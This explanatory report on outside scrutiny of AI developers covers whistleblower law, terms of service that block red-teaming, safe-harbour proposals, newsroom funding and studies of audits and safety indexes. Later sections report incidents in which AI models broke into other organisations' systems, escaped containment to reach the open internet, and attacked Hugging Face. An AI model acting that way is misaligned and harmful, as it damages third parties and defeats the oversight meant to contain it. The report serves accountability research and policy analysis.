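A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from sharing company information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it reveals no secrets. OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism in 2024, but Meta is still enforcing an agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a memoir about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

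Current employees may have even more to lose. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Many AI researchers also work in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, so they could lose the right to stay if they are dismissed.

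Companies also search for leakers. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, a few months after advertising for an "insider risk investigator," according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. It dismissed three more in October 2026, after an investigation that reportedly began with a press article about the design of its Astra model. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Encryption does little to protect sources when their employer asks to read the messages on their phones.

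Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three researchers said they were not the source of an article in The Information about the model. If so, the search for one reporter's source led OpenAI to fire people who were not that source. OpenAI defended its decision in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, saying that its safety teams see confidential work and can't collaborate without deep trust.

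Few companies promise to protect employees who go to the press. The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers on whether their whistleblowing policies protect employees who responsibly disclose information to the media when other channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger. Google scored 10, OpenAI scored 5, and the other seven, including Anthropic and Meta, scored 0. OpenAI also scored 0 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, a few months before it dismissed the three researchers. These scores measure written policies, which a company may not follow.

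### Whistleblower laws protect reports to officials

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger. The text of the law, published by FindLaw, lists who may receive such a report, and the list does not include journalists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

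The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill with support from both parties, has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues found that it doesn't mention going to the press or the public. The bill went to a committee in May 2025 and had not become law by July 2026, when they published their analysis.

| Who receives the report | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
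| A manager or colleague with authority to deal with it | Protected | Protected |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Not a listed channel |
| A federal agency | Protected | Protected if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Protected |
| A journalist | Not explicitly protected | Not mentioned |

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* raised doubt about whether SB 53 protects disclosures to Congress, because the law refers only to "a federal authority". An engineer who believed her company was hiding a dangerous test result could take the evidence to California's Attorney General with some protection. If she gave the same evidence to a reporter, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly stop the company from firing her.

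SB 53 limits protection even for reports to officials. When a danger breaks no law, it protects only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It protects other employees only when they report a violation of the law, and it doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators' staff at all. The federal bill would add contractors and former employees, but probably not evaluators' staff, who don't work for the developer.

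California's main penalty for a company that retaliates is also small, a fine of up to $10,000, although the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to block the retaliation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

There is a good case for sending whistleblowers to officials first, because officials can investigate without publishing trade secrets or information that would help an attacker, and a worried employee may be wrong. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if the company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the risks an employee might report. An employee who goes to officials could therefore find that none of them can act.

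Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information. They acknowledge that directly protecting disclosure to the public would be new in the United States, though some other countries do so. Because the bill covers only substantial dangers and violations of federal law, someone who leaked a document showing shocking but lawful conduct might still have no protection.

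For now, a source's main protection is usually the reporter's promise not to name them, but readers can't judge an unnamed person's motives. Documents reduce the need to trust the source, though a company may be able to work out who had access to a particular file.

### Testing a chatbot without permission

Reporters can avoid some of these problems by testing a product themselves. GIJN's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide* describes how the news site Rest of World analysed 3,000 images made by the image generator Midjourney and found that it reproduced crude cultural stereotypes. The reporters didn't need leaked code, but most leading AI products require testers to open an account and accept the company's terms of service.

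AI developers' terms of service often prohibit the most useful tests. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting past a model's guardrails. Asking a chatbot ordinary questions is unlikely to break such a rule, but a reporter testing whether a determined user could get instructions for a weapon has to attempt something the terms may forbid.

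The usual penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, after he showed that its model could reproduce copyrighted images. It gave no warning or explanation, and replacing accounts without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

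A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but could do more damage. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) explains that breaking terms of service is generally a civil matter, but companies may respond with legal demands or litigation as well as bans. In the United States, a company could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

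Evidence of how much this discourages people is limited. Longpre et al. relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues who had gone ahead with safety research, so they could not count the people who had given up. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a small newsroom planning an investigation can't count on a company to overlook a breach.

#### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

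In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research. The signatories included the Pulitzer Prize-winning investigative journalist Julia Angwin, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the eventual number of signatories at more than 350. Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that the proposal was meant to help journalists and artists as well as academic researchers.

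Under a legal safe harbour, companies would agree not to sue researchers who follow rules on protecting privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also agree not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Without the second promise, researchers might be safe from lawsuits but unable to finish their work.

Companies worry that malicious users would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve testers and take responsibility for misuse through their accounts, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. They argue that a company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

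OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to some research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the scope remained ambiguous. Later measures by companies have mostly been narrower than the letter asked for:

- In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to waive conflicting terms of service and not to sue over good-faith testing.
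- In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- In July, OpenAI (2026) offered up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that could defeat its biological safeguards, but only through a private programme.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* comes closest to the original proposal, but it covers only findings reported to the company and requires researchers to use them primarily to promote safety or security. A reporter investigating whether executives had misled the public might not qualify. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. Anthropic asks people who find security flaws to notify it before publishing, but says it supports their right to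 publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into the contracts of evaluators who work inside companies. This could help METR or Apollo Research, but not a reporter with an ordinary account. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies could use their own websites to publish clear permission to test and a promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation. None of the measures above gives journalists a general right to test a chatbot aggressively and publish what they find.

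### Who pays for coverage of AI?

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in the news outlet Semafor, revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays mostly early-career journalists to work in newsrooms for several months. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in NBC's story, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

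NBC quietly added a disclosure to its story. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Semafor that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre never directs coverage and keeps its funding separate from the fellows' work. He accused OpenAI of attacking independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

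NBC's story was about critics of OpenAI, one of whom helped fund the reporter's job. OpenAI had a fair complaint about disclosure, because readers would want to know about that funding and NBC should have told them from the start. But according to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding and not to the reporting, so the complaint gave readers little reason to think the story was false.

Even if a firewall keeps a funder from seeing drafts, the funder can still affect how many reporters cover AI and which subjects get attention. Tani credits Tarbell fellows with scoops, including stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

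Newsrooms have continued to accept the money. In October 2026, soon after reporting on evaluators' short deadlines, NPR announced a Tarbell grant for its AI coverage. Its editor Brett Neely discussed the grant on air in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, saying that NPR requires full editorial independence and doesn't show funders its work. Telling the audience up front was better than adding a note after a complaint.

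Publishers also do business with AI companies. According to the Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026), OpenAI is funding journalism projects and signing agreements for access to publishers' data, while Google and Meta are negotiating with publishers again. Other publishers have joined dozens of lawsuits worldwide that accuse AI companies of using their work without permission. Even publishers with no deal or lawsuit have money at stake, because AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

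A publisher paid by OpenAI might hesitate to upset it, and one suing OpenAI might welcome damaging stories. The New York Times, for example, has investigated OpenAI while suing it. Its September 2026 story about ignored warnings is still credible because the reporters had seen the messages. An outlet's financial interests are a reason to look closely at its evidence, but they don't show that a particular story is wrong.

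A news outlet's owner can also have a financial interest in what it covers. The Pulitzer Center cites reporting that the Washington Post published editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building data centres, often without clearly mentioning that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder in Amazon, a leading data centre operator. These were mostly opinion pieces, so they are not evidence that Bezos interferes with the Post's news reporting.

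### Faults in the coverage

Even a newsroom with no conflict of interest can cover AI badly. Investigative journalists in GIJN's guide complain that AI reporting too often follows hype and new technology, and pays too little attention to who holds power and who is harmed. Karen Hao, who has covered the industry since 2018, wants reporters to treat AI companies as powerful institutions, not only as makers of clever products.

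Reporters' dependence on companies for access makes their work harder. Someone who covers OpenAI every week needs its staff to answer questions, arrange interviews and explain new models, and may ask gentler questions for fear of losing that help. But contact with the company is also part of fair reporting, because the company may correct a mistake or confirm a document, as Meta did with its chatbot rules. To rely less on companies, reporters can ask users to export their own data from services such as TikTok, or collect data themselves. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism gathered thousands of price quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that it always charged surge fees, which were supposed to apply only in heavy traffic.

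Leaks can mislead because the leaker chooses what to include. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, leaks suggested that he was dismissed because of fears about a secret, very powerful model called Q*. Reporters had no way to test the model. Still, a newsroom that refused all partial leaks would miss most of what companies hide, and official announcements are selective too. Reporters can ask for the rest of a document, seek people who disagree with the source, and tell readers what the source might gain.

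The focus on novelty is easier to defend, since news is supposed to be new and a dramatic event can interest people in a subject they had ignored. Neely said that demand for NPR's AI coverage rose after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026. NPR used some of that attention to explain why people fear AI. But Neely admitted that his team took several days to grasp how serious the Hugging Face attack was, partly because the information came out in pieces. A newsroom that moves quickly to the next model release may never return to an incident once the full evidence is available.

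Technical claims are probably the hardest problem for reporters. They can accurately quote and attribute a company's statement that its model is safe, but the statement may still be false. Newsrooms can hire specialists or ask outside researchers to examine the evidence, as the Times did with Transluce. Some of those researchers rely on AI companies for access, and others belong to groups that campaign for stricter rules, so reporters should disclose those ties and consult people who don't share them.

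Collaboration lets newsrooms share technical skills and legal risks that few could manage alone. GIJN cites Lighthouse Reports, Wired, the Pulitzer Center and others, which jointly investigated software used to detect welfare fraud in Europe. They showed that the systems flagged people as suspicious with little explanation and that some people lost benefits as a result. In another project, the Latin American centre El CLIP, Brazil's Agência Pública and 15 other media partners investigated technology companies' lobbying.

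## Does outside scrutiny measurably change companies' conduct?

Companies often change something after a critical report, but that doesn't prove the report caused the change. A security breach, for example, can lead to both a news story and a fix. The company may have begun the change before the report, as OpenAI possibly did with its exit agreements, or reviewers may have recommended something it was already willing to do. A company's grade can also rise or fall because the graders changed their method.

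A fair comparison tracks companies that came under scrutiny and similar companies that didn't. Suppose safety failures fall from 20 to 10 a year in the first group and from 20 to 14 in the second. The best estimate is that scrutiny prevented four failures a year, because the other six would probably have disappeared anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without scrutiny. The surest way to arrange that is to choose the companies to scrutinise by lottery. Researchers also have to measure conduct separately from the reviewers' reports, because a reviewer who looks harder finds more failures and can make an improving company look worse.

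Researchers can't compare scrutinized frontier AI developers with unscrutinized ones, because there are only a few developers, all are under scrutiny at once, and they watch what the others do. The best evidence therefore comes from other industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the help of the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for an audit by a private firm. At about half of them, picked at random, they changed four things:

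1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

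The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The engineers also checked a sample of these plants and found that auditors under the old system often reported false readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

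Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new terms. Since the firms were the same, the terms must have made the difference.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

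The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern, since the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be penalized after an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when the reading was below 1.5 times the limit.

This is the strongest evidence available on outside auditing, because a lottery decided which plants got the new system. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall in emissions to 0.11 standard deviations. The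 experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for plants to learn how to corrupt the engineers as well. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

#### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditor can behave differently depending on who hires it. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use non-public information. An independent body could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and these would suit evaluations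 of AI companies.

Other parts of the experiment have no close equivalent in AI evaluation. Engineers can measure the particles leaving a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. No comparable instrument measures the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's research, so two honest evaluators could reach different answers. The law also required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, and the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas most outside review of AI developers is voluntary.

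There may also be less dishonesty to correct in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors invented data on a large scale, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators do. More often they lack time and access, and a central fund wouldn't fix that unless it came with a right of access.

### Face-analysis companies named in public

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only the access that any developer could buy. They sent the companies anonymised results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies about seven weeks later.

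In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups of people.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
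|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies did so within about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is evidence beyond the timing that the audit prompted the changes. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't improved.

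The comparison has 2018 figures for Kairos and Amazon but none for 2017. This is a serious weakness, because the two companies may have improved just as much as the named companies from a worse starting point. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them, and the named companies were not chosen at random. Buolamwini was studying the effect of her own audit, although a count of wrong answers leaves little room for bias.

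The companies' own statements were poor evidence of how well their products worked. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found about 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The chief executive of Kairos said publicly that he took the problem seriously, but his company's product still had a large accuracy gap.

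Pressure to improve one number may also lead a company to do so in a way that harms other people. To address the problem the audit found, IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs, whose subjects had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

Gender Shades could change companies' conduct more easily than most AI safety evaluations can. It produced a simple number, the companies evidently knew how to improve it, and fixing the problem made their products more accurate overall. Companies have a reason to resist safety measures that delay a launch or make a model less useful. The closest parallel in current AI is a public test of several chatbots for a fault that their makers can fix easily, such as dangerous replies to teenagers.

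### Towns that lose their newspaper

Researchers can't easily assign reporters to companies at random, but they can study what happens when newspapers close. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local daily closed, penalties for misconduct at nearby company facilities rose by 15.2% and the number of violations rose by 1.1%.

Heese and colleagues' data covered 10,647 facilities, including factories, shops and offices, belonging to 1,383 publicly traded companies. Between 2000 and 2017, US federal agencies penalised these facilities for 26,450 violations, more than half of which concerned workplace safety. They looked at 33 newspaper closures, which affected 1,357 of the facilities. They compared the three years before each closure with the three years after it, then compared any change with the change at facilities elsewhere in the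 same state.

A struggling local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to cut corners on safety, so Heese and colleagues checked whether this explained their results. They found that the effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper, where a closure would matter most, and at larger companies and those that local papers had covered more. A general economic decline would probably affect less prominent companies too. They also examined closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers but had no obvious connection with conduct at local factories. These closures were also associated with more misconduct.

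The study can count only violations that officials detected. If newspapers also help officials find misconduct, some of it went unnoticed after the papers closed, and the true increase was larger than the estimate. But some companies may have moved their misconduct to places without a newspaper, in which case total misconduct rose by less than the study suggests.

*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* found a similar pattern with a national newspaper. Companies around Boston became more likely to misstate their accounts after the Wall Street Journal closed its bureau there in 2009. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single closure. Earlier research on the press was mixed. Heese and colleagues cite one study in which Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in British and American newspapers, and another in which American companies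 did not change executives' pay after press criticism.

These studies help to measure the effect of having reporters around at all, which individual news stories can't show. A manager may behave better because a story is possible, and nobody would trace that improvement to an article. AI companies probably feel some of this pressure. But the violations in the newspaper study were breaches of existing law that an agency could penalize, while much of what worries people about AI developers, such as a rushed safety test, may be legal.

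### What OpenAI did with METR's advice

The evidence on AI developers themselves is more direct but much less rigorous. The clearest record of a company's response to outside advice comes from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do by retraining the model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and later published an account of how OpenAI responded to them.

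| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, although OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had marked six of the 17 as highly urgent, and it counted five of those as implemented.

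Some of the changes were substantial. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions, and asked for further checks on it. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the experts' scores. The version OpenAI had been using turned out to overestimate models' performance, so OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected version. It also trained gpt-oss on laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes, so that the test would come closer to measuring the worst case.

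The urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully accept was METR's call for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not reveal them. OpenAI was evidently more willing to improve a test than to commit publicly to what a bad result would mean.

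This record is unusually good evidence of influence because OpenAI itself listed which recommendations it had implemented and which it had not adopted, in an appendix to the model's system card. But the share it implemented, eight or nine of 17, does not measure how receptive the company is in general. OpenAI had told reviewers to suggest only things it could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out the most demanding changes. Other reviewers advised OpenAI at the same time, so METR may not deserve sole credit.

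The record also can't show whether the review made the release safer. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model's weights, and there is no public sign that the advice affected that decision. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account. It had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of its research, though METR said its conclusions had not changed.

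### Two scorecards for AI developers

Two regular indexes are meant to measure AI companies' conduct over several years. They are also meant to influence the companies, so one would hope to see the scores rise.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

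No company got more than a C+. The table compares these scores with those the Future of Life Institute gave the same companies a year earlier.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
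| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were not in the July 2025 edition, scored 0.87 and 0.33. Six of the seven returning companies improved, most by a quarter of a point or less, and the seventh, xAI, lost more than half a point. The institute had changed its indicators, so small changes in score mean little. OpenAI got a C in both July editions and a C+ in the winter edition between them.

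The experts' written findings are more informative than the averages. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the promises now depend on what competitors do. The institute had already been grading companies for well over a year, so reputational pressure was not enough to protect those promises. It may still have prevented something worse, but the index can't show this because it has no ungraded companies for comparison.

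The Future of Life Institute also reported that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This suggests that the law contributed more to the improvement than the institute's grades did.

The index relies on expert judgement, and the public can't see how each expert graded. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the July results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can still check the finding about weakened promises by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

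#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run an index with a narrower purpose. They check whether a company discloses each of 100 things about its main AI model and its business, such as the sources of its training data, whether outsiders tested the model for risks, and how it protects whistleblowers. The score is the number of satisfactory disclosures, so a company with poor practices can score well if it describes them clearly.

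*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The rise in 2024 is good evidence that an index can change what companies do. For that edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. They would have had little reason to publish it in that form and at that time if nobody had asked.

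The improvement did not last, but the fall to 41 overstates the companies' decline. The researchers made the criteria stricter in 2025 and added four companies, all with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Stricter criteria can't explain all of this, because some companies had stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

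Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, a published ranking may bring the least open companies up to the average without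 giving the leaders a reason to improve.

### What made companies change in 2026?

Both indexes gathered their evidence before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither covers the large changes that followed. OpenAI paused some training in August and paused work on its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. It has since cut off frontier training from the live internet and added one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also promised to disclose misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

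These changes came during the most intense period of reporting and outside review the industry had known, but sceptics can point to other reasons the companies had to act. Their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Several governments were preparing new laws. A company planning to sell shares to the public also needs investors to believe that it can control its products. The order of events can't separate all these causes, but it can help show what led to some of the changes.

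#### Containment

The incidents themselves best explain the pauses and the new containment rules. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI's own monitoring detected, and no reporter or evaluator prompted it. OpenAI announced the August pause eight days before METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had already shared drafts with the company, so it might have had some influence. But its agreement with OpenAI kept it from examining the safeguards, and any company would want to fix its safeguards after an attack like that.

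Yet OpenAI had known since May that models were reaching the open internet, and neither that nor employees' warnings had led it to pause. It acted much more forcefully after the July attack. That attack was more serious than the earlier episodes, but it also harmed another company and became public, so it is impossible to say how OpenAI would have responded if nobody outside the company had heard about it.

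Many people can claim credit for OpenAI's new review of models before staff use them. In July the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff began using it widely. METR had been making a similar argument since January 2025. Then a group made up mostly of copies of an unreleased research model attacked Hugging Face. The outsiders had identified the weakness in advance, but OpenAI seems to have needed the attack to act on it.

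#### Incident disclosure

Scrutiny more plausibly explains OpenAI's promise of regular disclosure. An attack gives a company a reason to improve its security, but not necessarily to tell the public about other, less serious cases. OpenAI made the promise only after outsiders had exposed the German wiki, which it had kept quiet about, and the promise directly addressed the failure they had just criticised.

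Staff pressure and planned share sales explain the timing less well, since both had existed for longer. Expected laws might explain it, because a company may volunteer information in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. But lawmakers' interest in the incidents depended partly on what companies, officials and reporters had revealed, so outside scrutiny would still have played some part.

#### Outside review

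The new access for evaluators probably had several causes. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise early in the year, but Anthropic and OpenAI made the most far-reaching promises in September. Both had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If METR's attention alone had been enough, all four companies might have made similar promises. But the comparison is weak because the companies also differ in size, leadership and funding.

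Outsiders had more influence on the details of the agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI could have responded to their incidents by hiring consultants who report only to management. Instead, METR won the right to publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, after negotiations that evaluators, researchers and journalists had partly made public. OpenAI's record that autumn was mixed. It signed agreements with four evaluators, but only weeks after dismissing the three safety researchers.

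Outsiders could test whether the change in disclosure lasts by measuring how long OpenAI takes to announce each incident after discovering it. In the Medicare case, six weeks passed between the security team's record of the breach and the Australian prime minister's announcement. If the delays stay short after public attention moves on, that would be fairly good evidence that the company now behaves differently. But this test requires OpenAI to publish the date it discovered each incident, which it has not done for the German wiki.

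## Can law make outside review binding?

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have done nearly all their work inside AI companies by agreement with those companies. A law could make outside review a duty, but its effect would depend on details such as who picks the reviewer and what happens when the reviewer finds a problem. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that has ordered frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits, starting in 2028.

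### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, as NPR noted. It requires developers to test models that pose "systemic risk", but they can do this testing themselves. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

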